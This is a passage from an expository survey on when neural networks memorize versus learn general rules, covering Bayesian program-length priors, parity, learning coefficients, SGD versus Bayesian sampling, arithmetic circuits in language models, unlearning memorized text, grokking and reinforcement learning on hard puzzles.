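Ray Solomonoff described such a learner in the 1960s. It gives each program a starting weight of 2^(−length), with the length in bits, so every extra bit halves the weight. It then discards the programs that contradict the data and predicts new answers by a weighted vote of the rest. This is a form of *Bayesian* learning, in which the starting weights are the *prior* and the weights after seeing the data are the *posterior*.

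Suppose the data are 1,000 random strings of 100 bits with their parity answers. Naming the secret subset takes 100 bits, and storing the answers takes 1,000. Each program also needs a short instruction for computing a parity or looking up an answer, which the calculation leaves out. Both programs fit the data, so the ratio of their weights is

2^(−100) / 2^(−1,000) = 2^900 ≈ 8 × 10^270

If anything, this favors storage, because a program that had to recognize the strings would need another 100,000 bits to store them.

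The ideal learner needs far fewer than 1,000 examples. With 90 examples, about 1,000 wrong subsets fit the data by chance, so the learner can't identify the right one. With 110, the chance that any wrong subset fits is about 0.1%, and the rule has about 1,000 times the weight of the stored answers.

The gap is largest when the data include all 2ⁿ possible strings.

| Positions | Bits to name the subset | Bits to store all the answers |
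|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 20 | 1 million |
| 30 | 30 | 1 billion |
| 100 | 100 | 10³⁰ |

The ideal learner then favors the rule by a factor of 2^(2ⁿ − n). This factor can't be much larger for any other task with yes-or-no answers on n-bit strings, because 2ⁿ bits are enough to store all the answers.

Ordinary gradient descent barely benefits from this advantage, because the gradient is nearly the same whichever subset is secret. A large enough network can still reach zero training error by storing the 1,000 answers, but the ideal learner gives that solution 2^900 times less weight than the rule.

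The ideal learner is useful only for comparison, since trying every 100-bit program would take about 10³⁰ attempts. For parity, Gaussian elimination finds the same rule quickly. For pseudorandom functions, researchers believe that no efficient method can find the rule, although the ideal learner would. A large gap between a trained network and the ideal learner therefore shows that training missed the best solution, but not that a better training method would find it.

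### The learning coefficient

A network's weights vary continuously, so its size in bits depends on how precisely someone has to specify them. *Singular learning theory*, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, measures this through volume. Let V(ε) be the volume of weight settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum. For small ε, and ignoring logarithmic factors,

V(ε) ≈ c × ε^λ

where c is a constant and λ is the *learning coefficient*. Halving the allowed loss divides the volume by 2^λ, so it takes about λ more bits to specify a good enough setting. A lower coefficient means a simpler solution in this sense. At an ordinary bowl-shaped minimum, λ is half the number of weights. It is lower if the weights can change in some directions with little or no effect on the loss.

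A model with a single weight w between −2 and 2 shows how this works. Suppose its loss is

L(w) = (w − 1)² (w + 1)⁴

The loss is zero at w = 1 and at w = −1, but it is much flatter around w = −1. The table gives the width of the region around each solution where the loss is below ε.

| Allowed loss ε | Width around w = 1 | Width around w = −1 | Share of the total around w = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
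| 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 90% |
| 0.0001 | 0.005 | 0.14 | 97% |
| 0.000001 | 0.0005 | 0.045 | 99% |

Each time ε falls by a factor of 100, the width around w = 1 falls by a factor of 10, so the *local* learning coefficient there is 1/2. The width around w = −1 falls by a factor of about 3.2, so the local coefficient there is 1/4. The *global* coefficient, which covers all the weight settings together, is also 1/4, because the flatter valley around w = −1 makes up nearly all the volume when ε is small.

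A Bayesian learner with a uniform prior over the range would favor the flatter valley more strongly as the data increased. Gradient descent with small steps goes to whichever valley it starts in. The hill between the valleys peaks at w = 1/3, so 42% of evenly distributed starting points lead to the sharper valley at w = 1, even though only about 1% of random settings with a loss below 0.000001 are in that valley.

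Dmitry Vaintrob uses this distinction to explain the gap in parity. He writes that the difference between "learnable" and "Bayes-optimal" solutions is closely related to the difference between the local and global coefficients. On this view, a network that has memorized its training data is in one valley of the loss landscape, while the general solution accounts for most of the good weight settings elsewhere. He doesn't do the calculation for parity, and the result would depend on the network, because a rule that can be written as a short program can still take up little volume in weight space.

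### Sampling at a raised temperature

Researchers can't measure the volume directly in a network with thousands of weights, so they estimate it by sampling. *Langevin sampling* starts from the trained weights and continues gradient descent with random noise added at every step. If it runs long enough, it visits each setting with a frequency proportional to

e^(−L(w)/T)

where the temperature T sets how much extra loss the sampler tolerates. If the volume follows the power law above, the average loss during sampling is λT above the minimum. Dividing the extra loss by T therefore gives the learning coefficient. In the one-weight example, at a temperature of 0.0001, a sampler that started at w = 1 would have an average loss of about 0.00005, which gives the local value of 1/2.

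The same sampler would give no information about the flatter valley, because to get there it would have to cross a hill where the loss is about 1.4. At this temperature, a setting at the top is less likely than one at the bottom by a factor of about e^(14,000). Raising the temperature makes the crossing easier in this example, but with parity the obstacle is a nearly flat region where the slopes give no direction. Langevin sampling uses the same slopes as gradient descent, so it faces much the same limits when those slopes are averages over many strings.

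A local estimate can therefore show how simple the current solution is, but not whether a simpler one exists. Someone who already knows the rule can build the general solution by hand and start a second sampler there. In modular addition, a network that groks reaches the general solution through training alone, so researchers can sample before and after test accuracy jumps. But Nanda and colleagues found that the general circuit starts forming long before the jump, so a sample taken while it forms would describe a mixture of the rule and stored answers.

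Sampling at several temperatures can reveal more about the solution that training did reach. In *Memorization-generalization in practice*, a later post in the same series, Vaintrob expects a rise in temperature to disrupt the least efficient circuits first, meaning those that lower the loss least for their complexity. A network with two weights shows the idea, with a standing for a rule that matters on every input and b for an exception that matters on one input in a million:

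L(a, b) = a² + 0.000001 b²

Suppose both weights lie between −1 and 1. At temperatures well below 0.000001, both have to be close to zero, and the measured coefficient is 1. At temperatures well above that but below 1, b can take any value with almost no increase in loss, so the noise erases the exception but not the rule, and the coefficient falls to 1/2.

Vaintrob predicts that in simple networks the coefficient will stay level over a range of temperatures and change where a group of equally efficient circuits disappears. The length of each level stretch would show how much those circuits contribute to lowering the loss. An experiment that looks for a particular circuit should succeed on the sampled network if the circuit survives at that temperature and fail if it doesn't. In his experience, sampling works well on toy models, but the post gives no measured coefficients for modular addition.

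A reader of the post objected that changing the temperature is the same as multiplying the loss by a constant, which doesn't change the local learning coefficient. This is true of the theoretical coefficient, which is defined in the limit where the allowed loss goes to zero. But at a finite temperature, the sampler measures how the volume changes around one level of loss, and the two-weight example shows that this can differ between levels.

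### Does gradient descent choose solutions by volume?

If gradient descent usually found the solutions that take up the most volume, the gap in parity would be an exception. Researchers have studied how closely training resembles Bayesian sampling since at least 2017, and the answer depends partly on whether they look near one solution or across several. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) describes training with a constant step size, which first moves toward one solution and then bounces around near it. With the right settings, this bouncing approximates a Bayesian posterior. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) points out that a true Bayesian sampler also visits different solutions in proportion to the evidence for each. Training could therefore match the sampler near the solution it reaches even if another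 solution has more evidence.

In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) trained a network a million times, with different starting weights, to tell odd from even digits using 10,000 handwritten images. They recorded how each trained network classified 100 test images, which can be classified in 2^100 ways. They then drew a million samples from an approximation to the Bayesian posterior and compared how often each classification came up in the two sets.

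The two methods largely agreed. A few tens of classifications made up 90% of the results for both, and the probabilities the two methods gave them usually differed by less than a factor of ten. The 913 classifications that both methods found accounted for 97.7% of the trained networks and 99.96% of the Bayesian samples. The average test error was 1.88% for training and 1.61% for Bayesian sampling. Mingard and colleagues found similar agreement with other kinds of network and other data, such as film reviews. They conclude that networks generalize mainly because simple functions take up much more of weight space, and that the training method makes a smaller difference.

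These experiments provide less evidence about hard rules. Mingard and colleagues discarded any run that didn't fit the training data within the allowed number of steps, and networks in their main experiment easily reached a low test error. On parity with many secret positions, trained networks would still perform at chance on new strings, so agreement on digits doesn't rule out a gap on parity.

Mingard and colleagues estimated the posterior with a Gaussian process, which matches a Bayesian network of infinite width. A Gaussian process uses fixed features, so gradient descent can outperform it on staircase functions.

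The strongest version of the claim is that training samples from the Bayesian posterior. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* calls this "likely false" for real networks. Langevin sampling would sample from the posterior in principle, but only after an unrealistically long time. Ordinary training has the additional problem that it doesn't match the posterior on small scales.

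### Guessing weights instead of training them

A more direct test replaces gradient descent with *guess and check*, which draws random weights until they fit the training data. If good solutions take up most of the volume of weight settings that fit, it should generalize about as well as training. Chiang and colleagues (2022) called this the *volume hypothesis* and reported evidence for it. Peleg and Hein (2024) found that guess and check did worse than gradient descent, but they could use at most 32 training examples because larger sets take too many guesses. Yang and colleagues (2026) used a sampling method from physics on larger datasets and found support for the hypothesis in many of their tests.

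In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) suspected that dataset size explained the disagreement. They used networks whose weights could only be +1 or −1, so the number of settings was finite. Their smallest network had 75,958 weights and therefore 2^75,958 settings. To estimate how many settings had each combination of training and test accuracy, they used a random walk that avoids combinations it has already visited often. The walk eventually visits rare and common combinations about equally, and how strongly it has to avoid each combination to do this shows how common that combination is.

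The researchers trained networks on 30, 300 or 600 images of digits or clothing. They compared the test accuracy reached by gradient descent with the most common test accuracy among weight settings that fit all the training images. Gradient descent's advantage generally shrank as the training set grew, which fits both sets of earlier results. But an image has many features that are each somewhat useful, so the trend may not carry over to a rule whose parts are useless on their own.

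The advantage of gradient descent has also been proved for *matrix factorization*, where the learner reconstructs a table of numbers with a simple underlying pattern from a limited set of measurements. The model represents the table as a product of several tables of weights. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) proves that as the model becomes wider, guess and check ends up doing no better on unseen measurements than a single random guess that ignores the data. Earlier work had shown that gradient descent generalizes well in such models.

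Depth has the opposite effect. Alexander and colleagues prove that, for a linear model with suitably scaled random weights, guess and check becomes perfect as the number of layers grows. Gradient descent did well throughout their experiments. It therefore finds a general solution that random sampling misses in a wide model, but it misses one that the ideal learner finds in parity. The results on images show that the two can also agree closely.

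### Solutions isolated in weight space

Even when there is no secret to find, a solution can be hard to reach because of the shape of the loss around it. The clearest case is the parity of all the bits in a string. Transformers can represent this rule for inputs of any length, but they have trouble learning it for long ones. *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) traces the difficulty to how strongly the answer depends on each bit.

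The *average sensitivity* of a rule is the number of bits that would change the answer if flipped one at a time, averaged over all n-bit strings. It is n for parity, because every flip changes the answer. It grows only as the square root of n for a majority vote, because a flip changes the answer only when the vote is close. It is 1 for a rule that copies the first bit.

A transformer mixes information from different positions by taking weighted averages, so in a long string of n bits, a single bit typically changes an average by only about 1/n. To make every bit decisive, the network has to amplify these differences. It can do this with *layer normalization*, a step that divides a list of values by their spread. If the spread is almost zero, the division greatly magnifies small differences. But a slight change in the weights can increase the spread and remove the amplification.

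Hahn and Rofin measure how fragile a solution is by its *sharpness*, the mean squared change in the output after a small random shift in the weights. They prove that if a sufficiently wide transformer computes a rule exactly with answers of +1 and −1, then for very long inputs and very small shifts

sharpness ≥ average sensitivity / n − a small term

The small term shrinks as the transformer becomes wider. For parity, the right side is close to 1, which is also the mean squared error of a network that always outputs 0. Any shift, however small, ruins the solution once the inputs are long enough. For the majority vote and the first-bit rule, the bound approaches zero, so it implies no such problem.

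They tested this on strings of 4 to 30 bits. Among the networks that learned their task, sharpness rose steadily with length for parity and hardly rose for the other rules. In 39 successful runs on 25-bit parity, sharpness jumped when the loss fell. When the network wrote down a running parity, sharpness stayed low even for strings of about 300 bits, because each step then depended on only a few values.

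The theorem describes the region around a solution, not the path that training takes. Hahn and Rofin also note that it concerns the limit of very long inputs and transformers in which every position can use information from every other. The theorem shows that the region is tiny, which makes it plausible that training misses it, but the successful runs show that training can still reach it on shorter strings.

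A Bayesian learner also has trouble reaching a solution that occupies a tiny part of weight space if its prior is spread over weights. Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026) prove in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* that the transformer weights that compute parity correctly on all long inputs have zero volume. Almost every random transformer has some long strings for which no single bit flip changes the output, whereas flipping a bit always changes parity. The weights that compute parity therefore have zero probability in the prior and also in the posterior, so this learner would never choose parity for all lengths, however much data it saw. The learner that weighs programs by length would settle on it quickly.

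A transformer's failure to learn parity for all lengths doesn't by itself show that gradient descent is worse than Bayesian sampling. An ideal learner that uses program length and one that uses weight volume rank solutions differently, so the solution that training reaches can fall short of the best one by the first measure but not by the second.

However, the theorem gives little information about any particular length. For long enough strings, it also rules out the first-bit rule, which transformers learn reliably at moderate lengths. It guarantees at least N^((D−1)/(2L)−5) insensitive strings, where N is the string's length, D the number of values at each position and L the number of layers. For a transformer with 32 layers and 4,096 values per position, this is about N^59. At 500 bits, that would exceed the total number of strings, so the guarantee can only begin at greater lengths. Kövér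 and colleagues acknowledge that it may begin beyond the lengths used in practice.

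## Evidence from language models

A language model learns from text that mixes many rules with facts and exceptions that follow no rule. This makes it much harder to tell stored answers from general circuits than in a network trained only on an addition table. Arithmetic offers the closest comparison with small networks, because researchers know how those networks can add.

### Two accounts of arithmetic

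In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied four language models with 6 to 70 billion weights. They gave the models prompts such as "226 − 68 =" and looked for the parts that produce the answer. They mainly used *activation patching*, which replaces the output of one part of the network with the output that part gives on a different prompt, such as "21 + 17 =". If the model's answer changes, that part helped produce the original answer.

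When Llama3-8B did arithmetic, a few attention components copied the numbers and the operation to the end of the prompt, where neurons in the second half of the network's layers produced the answer. About 200 neurons in each of these layers, or 1.5%, were enough for most of the model's performance. An automatic test matched 91% of the most important neurons with a simple pattern. One neuron, for example, responded to subtractions with a result between 150 and 180 and raised the scores of the numbers in that range. Nikankin and colleagues call the collection of such neurons a "bag of heuristics".

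A few such patterns can single out an answer. For 226 − 68, if one neuron promotes answers from 150 to 180, there are 31 candidates. If another promotes answers ending in 8, only 158, 168 and 178 remain, and a second range, such as 140 to 165, leaves only 158.

Each pattern is also useful by itself. For a model that starts with equal probabilities for all numbers from 0 to 1,000, knowing the range that contains the answer lowers the loss from 6.9 to 3.4. The smallest useful part of this solution is therefore a single pattern, which gradient descent can find without the others. This fits the training history of one model, Pythia-6.9B, whose final heuristics accumulated gradually between training steps 23,000 and 143,000. Nikankin and colleagues found no sign that these heuristics had replaced an earlier mechanism.

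Switching off all the neurons for one heuristic lowered accuracy on matching prompts, initially 95%, by an average of 29 percentage points. Switching off 25 neurons per layer, chosen from all the heuristics that applied to a prompt, brought Pythia's accuracy close to zero.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, reached a different conclusion about some of the same models. They tested GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The models represented each number by its position on circles with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100, and by a position along a line that depended on the number's size. Together, these form a kind of helix.

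To test whether the models use this helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark changed the first number in a prompt, then replaced the model's representation of it with the helix position of the original number. In GPT-J, this raised the original answer's score up to 86% as much as inserting the original number's actual representation did. They also found that the models represent the sum on the same circles. Layers 14 to 18 of GPT-J built this representation, and layers 19 to 27 turned it into an answer. They conclude that the models use the clock procedure known from small networks.

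Much of the evidence fits both accounts. For example, a neuron that favors answers ending in 8 can be described as implementing a heuristic or as reading a position on the period-10 circle. The accounts differ on how the parts work together. Kantamneni and Tegmark think the model first computes a position for the sum, while Nikankin and colleagues think many independent patterns each add to the answer's score.

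Neither set of interventions settles this, because removing neurons doesn't rule out an intermediate sum and inserting a helix doesn't show how the model combines two helices. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the trigonometric step and suggest that the clock may be one of several methods. Their evidence is strongest for addition, whereas Nikankin and colleagues covered all four basic operations. Both studies used numbers that the models read as single tokens, so a model that reads one digit at a time may work differently.

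Whatever method the models used, not all of them had a complete rule for addition. GPT-J got 80.5% of the two-number sums right, Pythia 77.2% and Llama 98%.

### Removing memorized text

*From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) compared arithmetic with other abilities by removing the weights that a model uses to recite text. The experiment started from the *curvature* of the loss, which measures how sharply the loss rises when the weights move in a given direction.

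In the earlier two-weight example, changing the weight for the rare exception hardly affects the average loss. For the same reason, the loss averaged over a large amount of text should look flat along weight directions that store single passages but stay curved along directions that many passages share.

Merullo and colleagues estimated these averages from about 20 million tokens for OLMo-2 7B, a model with public training data. They then removed the flattest directions from parts of three late layers. The edit reduced the share of memorized training passages that the model could complete word for word from 99.9% to 3.4%. For famous quotations, which the researchers had not used to choose the edit, the share fell from 99.9% to 16.1%. Other abilities declined much less.

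| Ability | Share of the original score that remained |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Answering questions from a supplied text | 93–99% |
| Answering factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Arithmetic-heavy problems | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorized text | 3–16% |

In one word problem, the edited model wrote the same correct reasoning steps as the original but then miscalculated the sum of 20, 80 and 160 as 220 instead of 260.

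This result could mean that the model had stored many sums, or that it calculates with a precise circuit that little of its training text needs. Merullo and colleagues leave both possibilities open. Their method sorts weights by how broadly the text depends on them, so a rarely used rule can look much like a stored passage. The same is true of Vaintrob's circuit efficiency, which measures how many cases a circuit handles for its size.

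A test on an image classifier gives clearer evidence that the flat directions store memorized answers. The researchers gave 10% of the training images random labels, which the network could only memorize. After a similar edit, the network gave the false label to 3.5% of these images, down from 81.6%, and the true label to 66.5%, up from 10.5%. Accuracy on new images rose from 67.0% to 71.7%. The network already had a general solution alongside the false answers, as in Doshi and colleagues' experiment on modular addition.

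The edit was less selective in the language model. The model's loss on ordinary text rose by about 0.18 per token, so the flat directions also contained something useful. Merullo and colleagues warn that removed passages may reappear after further training.

### Exceptions with no rule to find

Removing stored answers can hurt performance on new text because much of language cannot be derived from a shorter rule. For example, a model cannot work out who runs a company from the spelling of its name. Vitaly Feldman (2019) argues in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that a learner may have to memorize rare examples to get close to the lowest possible error on new data.

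Suppose a language has 100,000 exceptions that each appear on average once in a million examples, so together they make up 10% of the examples. In a training set of a million, about 37% of the exceptions appear exactly once, 26% appear more often and 37% don't appear at all. A learner that stores every exception it sees will get 3.7% of new examples wrong, compared with 7.4% for one that ignores exceptions it has seen only once. Some examples that appear only once are errors that will never recur, but the learner can't reliably tell these from genuine exceptions.

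The results from OLMo-2 are consistent with this argument. After the edit, accuracy on common kinds of fact, such as a country's largest city, changed by only a few points. Accuracy on a much rarer kind, companies' chief executives, fell by 78%. A language model that stores such facts has not missed a general solution, so memorization in a language model is not by itself evidence of conceptual hardness.

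### Combining and comparing facts

A model that has stored facts may still have to learn a rule for combining them. In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained eight-layer transformers on artificial facts to see when they learn such a rule. The models had to answer without writing intermediate steps.

In the *composition* task, the model had to combine two facts. For example, if Ann's boss is Ben and Ben lives in Rome, then Ann's boss lives in Rome. The training data contained roughly 40,000 single facts about 2,000 invented entities. It also included some of the combinations that follow from 95% of those facts. The other 5% appeared only as single facts.

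The model fitted its training data after about 14,000 steps, but at that point it got at most 9.2% of unseen combinations of facts right. After about 50 times as many steps, it was almost perfect on new combinations of facts that it had seen in other combinations. Even after 2 million steps, it had not learned to combine facts that it had seen only alone.

In the *comparison* task, the model had to identify, for example, which of two people is older. It again generalized late, but this time it also generalized to facts that had never appeared in a comparison during training.

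Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to the circuits the two models formed. In the composition task, the lower layers look up Ann's boss, then the upper layers look up where Ben lives. An ordinary transformer has separate weights in each layer, so the upper layers need their own copy of the second fact. Training doesn't lead them to store a fact that never appears as the second step. In the comparison task, the lower layers can look up both ages at once, so one copy of each fact is enough.

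Sharing weights between some layers improved generalization on the composition task, which supports the researchers' explanation. The result also shows that a rule learned late can still be incomplete, because the composition model had learned to chain only the facts it had stored in the right place.

During the delay, the composition circuit was missing the second lookup, and the first alone was not enough to replace the stored combinations. The lower layers strongly represented the intermediate entity throughout, but this representation had little effect on the answer at first. Its effect grew as the upper layers learned the second lookup.

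The general circuit may have eventually replaced memorization because it stores fewer entries. In the main run, the training data included 7.2 combinations for each individual fact used in them. Storing every fact and combination separately would take about 310,000 entries, while the general circuit needs at most two copies of the individual facts, or 80,000 entries. This gap widens with more combinations per fact. With 18 combinations per fact, the model got 96.7% of the unseen combinations right before it had finished fitting the training data.

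Adding entities while keeping this ratio fixed did not make generalization faster relative to fitting the training data. Wang and colleagues therefore argue that the makeup of the data matters more than its size. In modular addition, more data favors the rule because the capacity the rule needs stays the same, whereas in the composition task every new fact adds to the capacity that both solutions need. The two findings are compatible if generalization depends on how much capacity the rule needs relative to the stored answers.

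### Delayed generalization during pretraining

These models trained on the same facts many times, but most text appears only once during *pretraining*, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict the next token. The usual definition of grokking doesn't apply to pretraining because the model has no small training set to fit and then keep training on.

*Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (Li, Fan and Zhou, 2025) adapted it for OLMoE, a model with 7 billion weights, using ten copies of the model saved at even intervals during training. A passage counted as memorized once the model's loss on it became low and stayed close to its final value. To measure generalization, the researchers lightly trained each copy to follow instructions, then tested it on questions about mathematics, programming, common sense and chemistry.

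Benchmark scores began to rise steadily only after the model had memorized many passages, and mathematics and programming required more memorized passages than the other subjects. The passages were also grouped by when the model had memorized them, and each group was matched with similar test questions. In the mathematics groups shown, accuracy rose after the loss on the matching passages had leveled off, and the delay was longer for passages memorized later.

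This pattern is weaker evidence for grokking than it seems. A model can predict a passage accurately before it has trained on it, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that this is not memorization from repeated exposure. In a small network, accurate predictions on unseen data would count as generalization. The delay is also between doing well on two different tasks, predicting text and answering questions, while in grokking it is between doing well on seen inputs and doing well on unseen inputs in the same task.

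The matching is also a problem because Li and colleagues grouped the test questions by when the model started to answer them correctly every time. Accuracy in each group will therefore tend to rise around that point, regardless of what happened inside the model.

They also looked for changes that don't show up in the loss. In each layer, OLMoE sends a token to a few of many small subnetworks, called *experts*. After the loss on a group of passages had leveled off, the passages' routes through the experts became more similar. This fits the idea that the model was replacing separate treatment of each passage with shared circuits. The similarity of the routes correlated with benchmark accuracy at 0.93 to 0.98 in absolute value. But the comparison used at most ten copies of the model, and two quantities that both change steadily during training will correlate even if neither affects the other.

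### Puzzles that a model never solves at first

Reinforcement learning provides a more direct test of whether training can reach a solution whose parts are not useful on their own. A common method gives a reward only if the final answer is correct. If every attempt fails, they all get the same reward, and training has nothing to reinforce.

*RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao et al., 2025) introduces DELTA, a set of programming tasks for studying this situation. One part is based on Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game in which players build machines that sort robots by the colored tape they carry. The researchers invented a programming language for the puzzles, so the model could not have seen solutions in its training text. In one family of puzzles, the program must accept a tape only if it contains a certain sequence of colors.

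Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion weights, solved none of these puzzles in 128 attempts each. Training that rewarded only complete solutions made no progress. Sun and colleagues then rewarded the model for the share of test cases its programs passed. A program with an even chance of passing each of ten independent tests would pass all ten about once in 1,000 attempts, but would earn half of the partial reward on average.

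The partial reward rose for about 100 steps and then leveled off, with almost no complete solutions. But training on it had brought the model close enough for the original reward to work. After the researchers switched back, the success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps, then rose suddenly. The trained model solved all the test puzzles.

Sun and colleagues call this grokking, but during the flat period the model was also failing on its training puzzles, so the curve is more like the long plateau in sparse parity.

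As with parity, a flat curve can hide progress. Each training step used 768 attempts, which would produce less than one success on average at a 0.1% success rate and nearly eight at 1%. Each success makes later ones more likely, so steady growth from a very low level can look like a sudden discovery. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) offers a theoretical explanation for such plateaus and jumps. It suggests that rewards for final answers work best when the data contain a smooth range of difficulties, so that some tasks are always just within the model's reach.

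Even if all 12,800 attempts at the 100 test puzzles failed, the model's average success rate could have been about 0.02%, so "never solves" may mean "very rarely solves". This matters because some researchers argue that reinforcement learning only makes rare existing solutions more common. DELTA shows that training can turn a negligible success rate into a reliable skill, but it can't show that the original rate was exactly zero.

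Easier puzzles about recognizing patterns in the tape could replace the partial rewards in helping the model learn the target family. Puzzles that treated the tape as a number did not help, although they were about as difficult. On a harder family, partial rewards rose slightly and then leveled off, and the model never produced a complete solution.

*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) supports the value of partial rewards and finds similar limits. Partial rewards taught a model a behavior that was too rare for all-or-nothing rewards to reinforce. But one model that started further from the target was rewarded for how close its text came to the target text, and it never produced an exact match, even though its average partial reward rose to about 0.6.

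*The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) reports that on many difficult examples, models occasionally earned a reward throughout training but never became more likely to succeed. A lack of successful attempts therefore can't be the only obstacle to learning.

*RLVR landscapes for iterated multiplications can be benign* (2026) studies parity and related tasks in simplified models. In models whose settings could vary independently, a random sampling method solved the tasks without starting from easier examples. The paper attributes reinforcement learning's worse performance to its inability to drift between solutions with equal rewards. If so, the obstacle in these models is a stretch of solutions with equal rewards, rather than lower-reward solutions separating a poor solution from a good one.

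### Using a rule the model already has

A language model can find the parity of a long string by writing a line of code that counts the ones and checks whether the total is odd. This doesn't contradict the limits on learning parity, because the model already had the rule from its training text or from the question. Even if only some positions counted toward the parity and they were secret, the model could find them from labelled examples by writing and running a program for Gaussian elimination, without any change to its weights.

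Reasoning in text also changes the task, because intermediate steps make parity much easier to learn. A test of the original claim would have to train the model only on strings and final answers, and prevent it from running code or writing intermediate steps.

DELTA meets only part of this standard. Its invented language prevents the model from recalling a finished program, but each prompt explains the language and describes in words which tapes the program should accept. The model has to find a program that carries out a rule it has been given, whereas a network learning parity has to find the rule from examples.
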